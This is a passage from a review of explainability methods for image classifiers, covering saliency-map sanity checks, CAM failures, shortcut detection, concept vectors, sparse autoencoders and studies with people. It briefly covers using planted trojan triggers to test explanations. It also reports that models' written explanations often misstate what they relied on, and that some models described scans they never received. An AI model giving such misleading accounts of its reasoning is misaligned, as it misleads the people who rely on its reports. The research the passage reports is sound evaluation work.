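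When Adebayo and colleagues tested Integrated Gradients and ignored the signs of the scores, the outline of a bird survived several rounds of randomisation. When they kept the signs, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The outline survives because the method multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline. For a white digit on black, with a black baseline, the map is always zero outside the digit. The weights affect only the values inside it, so the digit's shape survives randomisation.

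In a second test, they shuffled the training labels and trained networks until the networks matched the shuffled labels on more than 95 per cent of the training pictures. A network can do this only by memorising, and on new pictures these networks did no better than guessing. Guided Backpropagation still gave positive importance to most of a handwritten digit, so a person could have mistaken the map for a sensible explanation.

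### What a changed map proves

Critics of the test accept the requirement but doubt that the test shows whether a method meets it. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) attribute the problem to the choice of task. A digit picture contains only a digit, and an ImageNet photograph usually has one object in the middle. Even a random network may respond mainly to that object, so getting similar maps before and after randomisation does not necessarily mean the method is flawed.

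They therefore built tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of the picture. In one task, each picture combined a photograph from one group of five classes with a photograph from another group, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label always came from the first group. They trained a standard network on these pairs to an accuracy of about 0.77. Guided Backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but both halves for a random network. The evidence is a set of example maps, but a few clear cases are enough to refute the claim that the method never depends on the network.

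Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two faults in the procedure. The first is that SSIM favours noisy methods. Two unrelated random noise patterns have an SSIM close to zero, so a noisy method appears highly sensitive to the weights. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which helps to explain why gradient methods do well on the test.

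The second fault is that randomising from the top leaves the lower layers unchanged. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can use it, so a faithful heatmap should leave the lake dark both before and after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Binder and colleagues prove a formula for this. For two equally large groups of activations, one at least ten times as strong as the other, it gives a probability of at most about 3 per cent that the weak group outweighs a positive contribution from the strong group under random weights. Many networks also have skip connections, which pass a layer's input on unchanged. In one such network, the class scores before and after randomising a layer were clearly correlated. A faithful heatmap should then stay similar too, and the test would penalise it for doing so.

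Binder and colleagues also compared the randomisation ranking with a deletion test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, in which they blurred the patches each heatmap marked as most important instead of removing them. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better than gradients and Integrated Gradients, roughly the reverse of the randomisation ranking. Blurring leaves some evidence in place, so this test is also imperfect. Binder and colleagues conclude that randomisation can show whether a heatmap depends on the model's weights at all, but cannot rank the methods that pass.

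Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test with two new versions. The first averages each heatmap over 50 slightly noisy copies of the picture before comparing, which removes much of the speckle. Gradient methods then scored worse, and the largest gap between methods shrank slightly, from 0.50 to 0.46 on one network. The second version instead measures how much more disordered the heatmap becomes once every weight is random. Guided Backpropagation ranked above the gradient methods on this version. Every method's heatmaps changed to some degree, so all the methods passed the yes-or-no test, but none came close to the disorder of a random map. A "heatmap" of random numbers did not always rank last.

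The result also depends on how researchers compare two maps. Grad-CAM counted as passing in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, but its SSIM scores on ImageNet were among the highest, close to those of Guided Backpropagation. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports a more extreme case for a transformer that produces its own heatmap. After randomisation, the map still had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original, but only 10.9 per cent of its most important patches were the same, close to the 10 per cent expected by chance. Smooth maps without negative values have high cosine similarity even when their peaks have moved.

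Researchers still run the randomisation test, but they expect less of it. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses it as a complementary diagnostic. It randomised the last three layers of a standard network and found that the maps from one method, SplitLRP, still had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals. This would disqualify SplitLRP under the original interpretation of the test, but under Binder and colleagues' interpretation it may only reflect the layers below. Deciding between the two would require randomising those layers as well.

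Passing these checks shows little more than that the heatmap depends on the network in some way. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the checks necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass and still be uninformative for the task. Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, compared 11 networks on images of pets and chest X-rays. Pretraining on a large dataset made the heatmaps depend more on the learned weights, but did not consistently move them onto the regions people had marked.

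### Highlighting what the network cannot see

Grad-CAM passes the randomisation test but fails a more specific one. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) built a network that cannot use the bottom of the picture. They took VGG16, a standard convolutional network whose last convolutional layer here has 14 rows of cells, and permanently set to zero all the weights connecting the lowest nine rows to the rest of the network. Cells higher up still respond to some pixels lower down, so only the bottom 54 of the 224 rows of pixels, or 24 per cent of the picture, have no effect on the output. The network remained a realistic classifier, with a correct first guess for 66.5 per cent of ImageNet pictures, compared with 71.5 per cent for the same network without the zeroed weights.

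They then made two sets of 100 pictures, each with one animal in the visible part and another of the same class in the invisible zone. One set joined pieces of real photographs, and the other came from an image generator. They measured the heatmap's strength inside the invisible zone (the square root of the sum of its squared values) as a share of its strength over the whole picture. The correct value is 0. The class-activation methods (Grad-CAM and its relatives) scored as follows on the joined photographs.

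| Method | Share of the map's strength in the invisible zone, per cent |
|---|---|
| Score-CAM | 19.9 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 |
| HiResCAM | 0.0 |

For comparison, a map with the same value everywhere would score 49 per cent, because the square root of 0.24 is 0.49. Grad-CAM therefore puts much less weight on the invisible zone than a uniform map would, while Eigen-CAM does no better. But any highlight in that zone is wrong, and a reader cannot tell it from the other highlights.

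Grad-CAM makes this error because it gives each channel a single weight. Suppose a channel has two cells, one at the top of the picture and one at the bottom, both with activation 3. The next layer multiplies the top cell by 2 and the bottom cell by 0, so the top adds 6 to the score and the bottom adds nothing. Grad-CAM averages the two gradients, 2 and 0, to get a weight of 1, so its map shows 3 in both places. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, for a simple network with random weights and more than 20 channels, the expected map is positive wherever the picture isn't black, including the half that the network cannot use.

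HiResCAM avoids the averaging by multiplying every cell by its own gradient, which gives 6 and 0 in the example. It gets a perfect score, but its heatmap is dark over all nine blocked rows of cells, or 61 per cent of the picture, even though the network receives information from more than half of that area.

Whether the result applies depends on the architecture. Many later networks, such as ResNet-50, average each channel over all cells before applying the final weights. Every cell then has the same gradient, so Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce the same map at the last layer, and this error cannot occur there. Taimeskhanov and colleagues leave such networks to future work.

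### When methods agree or disagree

When the correct explanation is unknown, a user might compute several heatmaps and trust the regions they share. Somani and Prasad, in *Rethinking Explainer Trust*, measured this overlap for one ResNet-50 classifier. On everyday photographs, the overlap between the regions marked by Grad-CAM and LIME was often below 0.4, where 1 means identical regions. Other pairs, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, had similarly low overlap.

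Some of the disagreement between heatmaps comes from their form. LIME scores whole segments of a picture and Grad-CAM produces a smooth blob, so their edges would differ even if both were centred on a bird's head. The methods also measure different things, since a gradient measures the effect of a small change in a pixel and LIME measures the effect of removing whole segments. Low overlap therefore doesn't prove that any one map is wrong, but it does mean that "the region the network used" depends on the method, and most users see only one map.

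Somani and Prasad treat agreement between heatmaps as a sign of stability. They combine several maps, giving more weight to those that are confident and close to the consensus. On two of three datasets, the combined map overlapped better with the outlines of objects than any single map did. This overlap measures localisation, and they acknowledge that a classifier need not use the whole object. Methods can also agree on the wrong region. In the blocked network, seven of the eight class-activation methods highlighted a zone that had no effect on the output, so a user who followed the majority would have made the same mistake.

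### Planted triggers

A *trojan* is a response that someone has deliberately trained into a network, so that a trigger, such as a small patch pasted into the picture, produces a chosen output. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper and colleagues used trojans to test heatmaps under favourable conditions, with the trigger present in the picture. For each of 16 methods, they measured the average difference per pixel between its maps and a correct map that was 1 on the trigger and 0 elsewhere.

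Most methods beat an edge detector most of the time, but only the oldest and simplest, the sliding grey square of Zeiler and Fergus, consistently beat a blank map. A heatmap can lose to a blank map and still be useful. If the trigger covers 5 per cent of the picture, the blank map has an average error of 0.05. A map with a value of 1 on the whole trigger and 0.06 everywhere else has an error of 0.057, although a person would spot the trigger in it at once. The grey square probably does well because covering the trigger removes the cause of the output, while covering anything else changes little.

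Casper and colleagues also tested *feature synthesis* methods, which generate pictures that push a network towards a chosen output. Such a picture could in principle reveal a trigger that appears in none of the user's photographs, whereas a heatmap can only mark something in the picture it is applied to.

### Planted shortcuts

That limitation is serious for shortcuts, since users often don't know which cue to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models to estimate age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and name dog breeds. For one class in each task, they added a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background to the training pictures.

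To confirm that the networks had learned the shortcut, they added the cue to pictures that each network had assigned to other classes. If more than 85 per cent of these pictures switched to the class linked to the cue, they treated the network as relying on it. For comparison, they used networks for which fewer than 10 per cent switched. They used SSIM to compare heatmaps with each other and with an ideal map that highlighted only the cue. On their scale, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. The table gives the results for plain gradients and the hospital tag.

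| Comparison | Hand | Knee | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that relies on the tag, tagged picture, against the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Network that ignores the tag, tagged picture, against the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| The two networks against each other, picture without a tag | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.42 |

The results in the first row favour heatmaps, because the maps do locate the tag when it is visible in the picture. Guided Backpropagation did best here, with 0.76 to 0.88.

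The second row weakens much of this, because the heatmaps of a network that ignores the tag resemble the ideal map almost as closely, and for dogs more closely. Guided Backpropagation also had the most false alarms on the X-rays and the dogs, with scores of 0.61 to 0.81. SSIM counts areas that are dark in both maps as similar, which may inflate all of these figures when the tag is small. But Clark and colleagues' watermark experiment gave a similar result. A bright tag on a heatmap is therefore a reason to test the network for a shortcut, but not yet evidence of one.

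The third row describes a user who has never thought of the tag and looks at ordinary pictures. The two networks' maps differ a good deal, but this user has only one of the networks, and the pictures contain no tag for its maps to highlight. Noisy gradient maps of two networks would probably differ even if neither had learned a shortcut. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps don't alert a user to an unsuspected cue. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes this general conclusion and argues that some post-hoc explanations may be effective even when the user doesn't know the shortcut.

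Every heatmap method struggled with the blurred background, whether or not the user knew about the blur. This blur has a location, unlike the file-format traces in the marketplace detector, so a perfect heatmap would highlight the background. But the heatmap would not distinguish a blurred background from a sharp one, so its reader would most likely conclude that the network had learned something about the scenery, such as grass behind the dogs.

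TCAV, which scores concepts that the user names, detected the networks' reliance on the tag and the stripes when the user tested for them. It raised fewer false alarms than the heatmaps but, like them, did poorly on the blur. When the tag was not on the list of concepts, the scores for the remaining concepts gave no sign of a problem.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For a network with a shortcut, the median answer was 4 among people who saw no explanation and 3 among people who saw heatmaps, whether or not they knew in advance about the possible shortcuts. Only those who knew about the shortcuts and saw TCAV scores rejected the network, with a median of 2. The heatmaps may have made people a little warier, but they did not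 help them identify the fault.

This helps explain why heatmaps have succeeded in other cases, such as the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow behind them. Snow is visible, separate from the animal and easy to name, so anyone who sees it highlighted can guess the problem.

### The same place, different content

Texture and shape are harder to tell apart with a heatmap because they share a location, like the zebra's stripes and outline. Geirhos and colleagues studied them in 2018 with *cue-conflict* images, which combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. An output of "cat" means the network followed the shape, and "elephant" means it followed the texture. People mostly chose the shape, while standard networks trained on ImageNet mostly chose the texture.

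Burgert and colleagues (2025) dispute that conclusion. They object that such images force a choice between two cues, which doesn't show how much a network needs either of them. They instead suppressed shape, texture or colour separately and found that the networks relied mainly on local shape (the form of small parts). The balance varied between fields, and medical imaging networks relied more on colour.

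A heatmap could not have settled this dispute, because networks that use the elephant skin, the cat's outline or the shape of small parts could all have similar maps, as the zebra classifiers did. Both groups instead changed the content of the picture and recorded the network's output.

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) is a collection of computer-drawn birds assembled from parts such as beaks, wings and tails. The program that draws them can omit a beak without leaving a hole in the picture, and the change in the model's output shows how much the beak mattered. A heatmap can earn a perfect score by ranking the parts correctly, but even that heatmap wouldn't show whether the beak's colour or its shape mattered. Drawing the same beak in another colour would test whether colour did.

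Heatmaps are therefore most useful for a cue that occupies a distinct region of the picture and that a reader can recognise on sight, such as a tag or a pasted patch. Even then, the map only helps a reader decide what to test, and a reader who already suspects a tag can test for it without a heatmap. Adebayo and colleagues established that their networks relied on the tag by adding it to other pictures and counting how many of the networks' labels changed.

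## Tests of concept explanations

An explanation such as "the striped texture raised the zebra score" combines several claims, and one can be false while the others are true. In the imaginary networks A and B, anyone who looked at the pictures that activate the stripes channel would correctly name it "stripes". But network B gives the channel a weight of 0, so the name helps to explain only A's output.

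A concept is *legible* if a person can tell what it stands for and predict which new pictures will activate it. It is *present* if the network's activations follow the named property rather than something that accompanies it. It is *used* if the class score depends on it. In network B, "stripes" is legible and present but not used. Traces of a file format can be present and used without being legible.

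| Claim | Test | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Legible | A person or a language model studies some pictures and predicts the activity on others | Whether the property or its usual companion causes the activity |
| Present | Researchers compare the activity with human labels, then edit only that property in a picture | Whether the class score depends on it |
| Used | Researchers delete or strengthen the concept inside the network and compare the effect with that of a random direction | Whether the name is right |

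### Different example pictures, different concepts

The example pictures behind a concept vector usually come from outside the network's training data. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) explained one network, which sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, using two different collections of labelled pictures. One method fits a weighted list of concepts to the network's outputs. It explained "hockey arena" by grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with the first collection, and by plaything and road with the second. Another method names single units. It gave 60 of 123 units very different names with the two collections, including one unit that it named "pool table" with the first and "horse" with the second.

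TCAV's vectors also differed between the two collections. Ramaswamy and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the two vectors for each of 32 concepts, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. The average was 0.078, although most of the vectors separated pictures with the concept from pictures without it quite well. A layer has hundreds of dimensions, so many directions can separate the pictures, and the one learned from each collection tends to also encode whatever appears with the concept there. Dogs, for instance, appear in 12.0 per cent of one collection and 0.5 per cent of the other. Two nearly perpendicular vectors can yield opposite TCAV scores for the same concept and class.

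Ramaswamy and colleagues also questioned whether the concepts are plausible steps towards the class. Explaining "bathroom" by "toilet" suggests that the network detects the toilet first and infers the room from it. They trained simple classifiers to detect each concept from a standard network's activations and scored them on a scale that makes rare and common properties comparable. The median score was 7.6 per cent for concepts and 37.5 per cent for scenes. "Bathroom" scored 43.3 per cent, while its five most important concepts scored 39.9 (toilet), 18.8 (shower), 12.6 (countertop), 11.1 (bathtub) and 9.6 (screen door). They conclude that an explanation can only be correct if its concepts are easier to learn than the class. That seems too strong, because a network could combine several unreliable signs, such as a probable toilet and a probable countertop, into a fairly reliable prediction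 of "bathroom". But the scores are evidence against reading the concepts in an explanation as a sequence of confident detections.

Long lists of concepts are also hard to read. In an experiment with 125 people, participants ticked the concepts they could see in a photograph, and a program added up the weights of the ticked concepts for four candidate classes. With 8 concepts, people recognised 71.7 per cent of those in the picture and took a median of 17.4 seconds. With 32, they recognised 56.8 per cent and took 46.2 seconds. The class with the highest total matched the network's output 63 to 65 per cent of the time, whatever the number of concepts. People who saw only example pictures of each class matched it 60.0 per cent of the time and needed 11.6 seconds. Individual results varied widely, so the concepts' small advantage in accuracy may be due to chance. Most participants preferred lists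 of 8 to 32 concepts, while some published methods choose from more than a thousand.

### Entangled concepts and disagreeing layers

Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, built a set of computer-drawn pictures to test concept vectors where the right answer is known. Each picture contains several small objects with a colour, a shape and a texture, and the researchers control which combinations can occur. The vectors for "red" and "triangle" were unrelated when every colour appeared with every shape, slightly similar when only triangles could be red, and almost identical when red and triangle always occurred together.

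This affected the TCAV scores. One class consisted of pictures with a striped triangle, so colour was irrelevant to the label. In the first version, only "stripes" and "triangle" had high scores across several layers. In the second, "red" scored high as well. Nicolson and colleagues consider this score misleading, because the network correctly classified all 2,374 test pictures with a striped triangle, whatever the triangle's colour. The network therefore doesn't need red to recognise the class, but it could still use red as extra evidence for a triangle, which would never cause an error if only triangles are red. Testing it on a striped red square would show whether it does.

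A concept's effect can also differ between layers. For the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" counted in favour at one layer and against at the next, although simple classifiers could identify the shapes from every layer with more than 93 per cent accuracy. Nicolson and colleagues measured the agreement between layers on a scale from 0, where half the layers give the opposite result to the other half, to 1, where all give the same result. The average was 0.84 for the drawn pictures and 0.87 for an ImageNet network. The value was 0.5 or less in 23 and 14 per cent of cases respectively, which means that at least a quarter of the layers gave the opposite result to the rest. They also proved that vectors in two layers can have exactly the same effect only if the computation between the layers is linear, apart from a repeating component that real networks are unlikely to have. A TCAV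 score from a single layer therefore applies only to that layer.

The position of the concept in the example pictures also matters. Vectors trained on stripes in the left half of the picture encoded "stripes on the left". Nicolson and colleagues used such vectors to show both what the network responded to and where. For a class defined as "striped triangles on the left", the left-hand vectors scored high, while the right-hand ones often did not differ from chance.

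Researchers must also choose the pictures *without* the concept. For clinical signs in photographs of skin lesions, vectors trained to distinguish lesions with a sign from random lesions did so with only 50 to 65 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 50. Nicolson and colleagues therefore also trained vectors against lesions that experts had marked as lacking the sign, and found that this choice can change what a vector means. They recommend computing vectors at several layers and checking that related concepts are as similar as expected.

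### Can a language model guess what a feature means?

Sparse autoencoders need no labelled pictures for training, but someone still has to interpret their features. Chiaburu and colleagues automated this step to measure how legible the features are, adapting a procedure from research on language models. They divide each picture into a grid of 4 by 4 patches, and a vision-language model captions each patch. For each feature, they take the ten pictures that activate it most. A language model receives the patch captions of five of these pictures, with the feature's activation on each patch as a whole number from 0 to 10, and guesses the common concept. It then uses this guess to predict the activation on each patch of the other five pictures and of five random ones from their captions. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. For one feature, the model guessed "green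 vegetation" and scored 0.76.

Chiaburu and colleagues applied the procedure to 27 combinations of autoencoder, vision model and picture collection, usually with 200 features each. Average scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43, even though the autoencoders accounted for 89 to 99 per cent of the variation in the activations. Shuffling the captions in one configuration lowered the score from 0.35 to −0.01, so the captions carry relevant information. They also lose some, since they tend to be generic. A low score may be due to an obscure feature, a poor caption or a poor guess.

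They compared this score with six standard measures of autoencoder quality. One of these, the monosemanticity score, measures whether the pictures that activate a feature resemble one another. It did not correlate with the new score, and neither correlated strongly with any other measure. Only three pairs of measures correlated strongly, two of them in the opposite direction from the theory's prediction. For instance, autoencoders with fewer active features tended to have more near-duplicate directions. The 27 combinations involve only three types of autoencoder, so some of the correlations may reflect differences between the types. But the choice of score can still change which features look more legible. On bird photographs, one autoencoder's features were more legible than the vision model's own units according to the new score (0.35 against 0.28), but less legible according to the monosemanticity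 score (0.050 against 0.060).

To check the score against people, Chiaburu and colleagues recruited 21 participants and kept the answers of 16, excluding those whose descriptions were missing or very vague. Participants saw five pictures with a feature's activation marked on each patch as low, medium or high, described the concept, and then marked the patches of ten new pictures. The task covered only two features, branches and water, but still took 25 minutes on average. People's markings correlated with the actual activations at 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water, compared with 0.66 and 0.88 for the language model. Across 14 pictures, the model tended to do well where people did well, with a correlation of 0.62 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). This supports the procedure for features that are easy to name, but the study did not test obscure ones.

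Both features describe the background of bird photographs. A bird classifier that relied on "water" to identify a gull would be using a shortcut, and no legibility score can show whether it does.

Describing a feature in words also loses information. Gu and colleagues tested a language model on bird photographs. It was right 66.3 per cent of the time when it was given a feature's top pictures, and 62.8 per cent when it was given a description it had written from such pictures.

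### Comparison with random features

A legibility score means little unless we know what a meaningless feature would score. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) applied the logic of Adebayo and colleagues' heatmap tests to autoencoders, working mainly with language models.

The first test used artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real networks, four types of autoencoder accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the activations. But three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions, nearly all of them among the most common, and the fourth recovered 43 per cent. If the same holds for vision models, an autoencoder could easily miss a shortcut that occurs in few training pictures.

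They then trained autoencoders on the activations of a real language model, with part of each autoencoder frozen or constrained. In one, the feature directions stayed at their random starting values. In another, the directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with those values. In a third, the encoder, which determines when each feature is active, stayed random. The table gives results for one type of autoencoder. The second column is the share of variation the autoencoder reproduced. The third is the accuracy of recognising a concept, such as positive sentiment, from a single feature, where guessing would score 0.5.

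| Autoencoder | Variation reproduced | Recognising a concept | Editing a fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions nearly fixed | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The autoencoder with nearly fixed directions also had a legibility score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained one. The last column reports an intervention test, in which a program copies selected feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. Because the program learns which of tens of thousands of features to copy, it can find a useful combination even among directions that training barely moved from their random starting points. A successful edit therefore shows that the chosen directions can control the output, but not that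 the network computes with them.

The most successful baseline is only partly random, because a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to something it learned (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). The autoencoders with fully random parts did clearly worse at editing, and in 20 of 30 comparisons on that task the fully trained autoencoder was significantly better than its baseline counterpart. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a rejection of autoencoders. For vision, they only compared trained and random CLIP autoencoders by eye. Some trained features at two layers were clearer than the random ones, but many at two other layers were ambiguous.

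### Checking features against human labels

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, tested whether vision features match the properties that people see. They trained autoencoders with 128 to 4,096 features on the activations of CLIP and DINOv2, using bird photographs with 312 labelled attributes and everyday scenes with 80 labelled kinds of object. For each label, they searched for up to three features that together are active on the pictures with that label and inactive on the others.

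Such a match is still a correlation. One feature matched to "sports ball" responded to tennis scenes in general, including a picture with no visible ball. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image generator to change one property at a time. They made 2,933 pairs of bird pictures that differ in one attribute, such as a solid or a spotted breast, and 2,534 pairs of scenes in which the generator had removed one kind of object. If an attribute counts as 1 when any of its matched features is active and 0 otherwise, the score for an edit is

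(average change for the added attribute) − (average change for the removed attribute)

Suppose the features for "spotted" switch on in 30 of 100 pairs and off in 5, and those for "solid" switch on in 10 and off in 20. The score is then 0.25 − (−0.10) = 0.35.

On this test, untrained autoencoders and random activations scored close to zero, while trained autoencoders scored clearly higher. The monosemanticity score hardly distinguished the three, and another standard measure rated the untrained autoencoder above the trained ones. The two studies do not conflict, because Korznikov and colleagues' handicapped autoencoders still learned something and were therefore harder to beat than Klotz and colleagues' controls.

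Good matches with the labels often, but not always, came with strong responses to edits. For one type of autoencoder on the bird pictures, the match with the labels improved as the number of features grew to 2,048, while the response to edits peaked early and then fell sharply. Larger autoencoders have more features that match the labels by coincidence. On the scenes, the best matches did not predict the best responses at all. Klotz and colleagues recommend using autoencoders of moderate size and always running both tests.

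The edits are imperfect. In a blind check, people rejected about 11 per cent of the bird pairs that an automatic filter had passed. Features matched to unedited attributes also switched on or off in 21 per cent of cases for birds and 12 per cent for scenes. The study gives firmer evidence than labels alone could that the model represents these concepts, but it involves no classification decision, so it does not test whether the model uses them to classify images.

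### Deleting and steering

Testing whether a model uses a feature requires changing the feature and measuring the output. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) set the most active sparse features in CLIP to zero or reversed their sign, and CLIP's accuracy at matching pictures to class names dropped sharply. But removing the largest components of any representation would do damage, so attributing the loss to particular features requires controls like Sharma's, such as deleting a random feature.

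An effect limited to one class is better evidence. *SALVE* (2025) suppressed the dominant feature of one class at a time in a convolutional network and a vision transformer. Accuracy on that class stayed stable until the suppression passed a threshold, then collapsed as the network assigned the pictures to other classes. Accuracy on the other classes held up. Recognition of the class clearly depended on the feature, but a feature that dominates a single class may encode the class as a whole rather than a property such as its texture.

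A weak effect is harder to interpret because, as *SALVE* notes, other features can still support the same class after the deletion. The measurement can also fail for technical reasons. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes such a failure in a small artificial model whose true features were known. The autoencoder had learned one direction with its sign reversed, which counts as a correct match. The steering program therefore pushed the feature the wrong way, into a region where the model's output stays at zero, and measured an effect of 0.0.

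The usual map of where a concept occurs can also highlight the wrong part of a picture. Patches in a vision transformer exchange information, so a feature may be active on one patch because of evidence in another. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) tested this in CLIP by revealing a picture patch by patch and recording how quickly a feature regained its activation. The activation returned far faster when the test revealed the patches that an attribution method had marked as causes than when it revealed the patches where the feature was most active.

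### Explanations that models write themselves

Vision-language models can name properties without any access to their activations. *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* tested four such models by giving them a few labelled pictures of two to four classes and asking them to classify a new one. The models gave only the label in one condition and also had to justify it in the other four, in formats ranging from free prose to formal logic.

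Accuracy fell step by step, from 93.8 to 90.1 per cent, a difference of about 15 of the 416 answers per condition. The drop is small, but it means that the request to explain changed some of the model's decisions. The written reasons therefore do not necessarily apply to the answer the model would have given without the request.

A separate language model then judged each explanation on nine scales, such as whether every claim was visible in the picture and whether the features distinguished the class from the alternatives. On six of the nine, its scores agreed fairly well with those of three researchers who rated 192 explanations. Explanations that named distinguishing features tended to accompany correct answers. But the judge received only the picture, the candidate labels and the model's written output, with no information about the model's computation. If a model recognised a zebra by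 the grassland but wrote "black and white stripes", its explanation would match the picture and could earn full marks. The correlation between good descriptions and correct answers could also arise without any causal link, because an easy picture makes both more likely.

Correctly naming a property of a picture shows only that the model can describe the picture, and sometimes not even that, since audits have found models that describe medical scans they never received. Testing whether the model used a property such as stripes requires changing the stripes and running the model again. Earlier research on language models gives reason to expect mismatches between a model's explanation and what it used, because the models' answers often did not depend on their written reasoning, and the reasons they gave were often plausible but misleading.

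### Which objections to heatmaps return

Concept explanations share several problems with heatmaps, in a different form. Some heatmaps hardly changed when the network was randomised, and some measures of concept quality are nearly the same for untrained autoencoders as for trained ones. Integrated Gradients depends on the baseline image, and a concept vector depends on the example images and the layer. Heatmaps highlighted a hospital tag even for networks that ignored it, and the concept "red" scored high for a class that has nothing to do with colour. A list of concepts chosen in advance also cannot reveal a shortcut that is not on it. Autoencoders reduce this problem but do not remove it, because they tend to miss rare features.

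Concept explanations partly overcome heatmaps' inability to separate properties in the same place. Researchers can distinguish networks A and B by removing the "stripes" direction, but not by comparing heatmaps of the flank. Properties that always occur together can still share a direction, as red and triangle did, but researchers can break that link by editing pictures. Naming a concept also allows a more specific prediction than highlighting a region. The claim that the network used the stripes implies that repainting them will change the score, so an experiment can refute it.

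However, concept names can mislead. When an explanation highlights an animal's flank, readers know they still have to work out which property mattered. They cannot tell from the label "striped" that the vector also encodes fabric, or that a different set of example pictures would have produced a different vector.

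## Experiments with people

Only an experiment with people can show whether a heatmap or a concept name helps its readers, and researchers rarely run one. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI of every kind. Of these, 253 mentioned some form of test or feedback involving people in the title or abstract. The researchers read those 253 and found that 128, or 0.7 per cent of all the papers, had tested an explanation method on people. A news page from their employer, MIT Lincoln Laboratory, gives the count as 126.

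The true share is probably higher, because the search included phrases such as "human evaluation" and "user feedback" but not "user study", a common name for such an experiment. Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, analysed 607 explainable AI papers with user studies, which would still be only about 3 per cent of the 18,254.

Many of the existing studies are also weak. Pičulin and colleagues report that most do not compare the explanation with a baseline or a placebo, which looks like an explanation but carries no information about the model. Of the 128 papers Suh and colleagues counted, 13 did not report how many people took part, and in many, researchers asked participants little more than whether they found the method explainable.

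### Predicting the predictor

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) ran one of the largest experiments on heatmaps, with 1,150 people recruited online. They reasoned that people who understand a classifier should be able to predict its output on new pictures, including its mistakes. They call a person who does this a "meta-predictor".

In each of three rounds, participants studied five pictures with the classifier's label for each, and most participants also saw heatmaps. They then guessed the classifier's label for seven new pictures without heatmaps. Colin and colleagues left out the heatmaps at this stage because a method that encoded the label in the heatmap would otherwise get a perfect score without teaching participants how the classifier works.

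One group studied the same pictures and labels without any heatmap. Another group saw a placebo, a map of whatever stands out in a picture, computed without the classifier. The usefulness of an explanation after K training pictures is

utility(K) = accuracy of people trained with the explanation / accuracy of people trained without it

and the overall utility score summarises the three rounds. With photographs of huskies and wolves, for example, people who had seen Grad-CAM maps were right 77.6, 85.7 and 84.1 per cent of the time, against 55.7, 66.2 and 62.9 per cent for people without heatmaps. The three ratios are 1.39, 1.29 and 1.34, and the overall score is 1.34. A score of 1 means that the explanation made no difference.

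The husky and wolf photographs recreate an example from the researchers who introduced LIME. They trained a classifier on biased photographs, and it learned to tell the animals apart by the background, such as snow or grass. When they asked people whether they trusted this classifier, LIME's explanations helped people notice the problem. Colin and colleagues trained the same kind of network on similar photographs but measured what people could predict rather than whether they trusted the classifier.

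They added two harder tasks. In one, a network sorted leaves into two plant families that cannot be told apart by overall leaf shape, so participants had to notice details such as veins and margins. The other used a standard ImageNet network and two classes it often confuses, red fox and kit fox. In the husky and fox tasks, the network had mislabelled half the pictures, so a participant who simply named the animal would be right only half the time.

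Colin and colleagues screened out careless participants and analysed the answers of the remaining 723, about 30 for each explanation in each task. The table gives the utility scores. The last three rows come from Fel and colleagues, who later ran the same test on concept explanations.

| Explanation seen in training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Red fox or kit fox |
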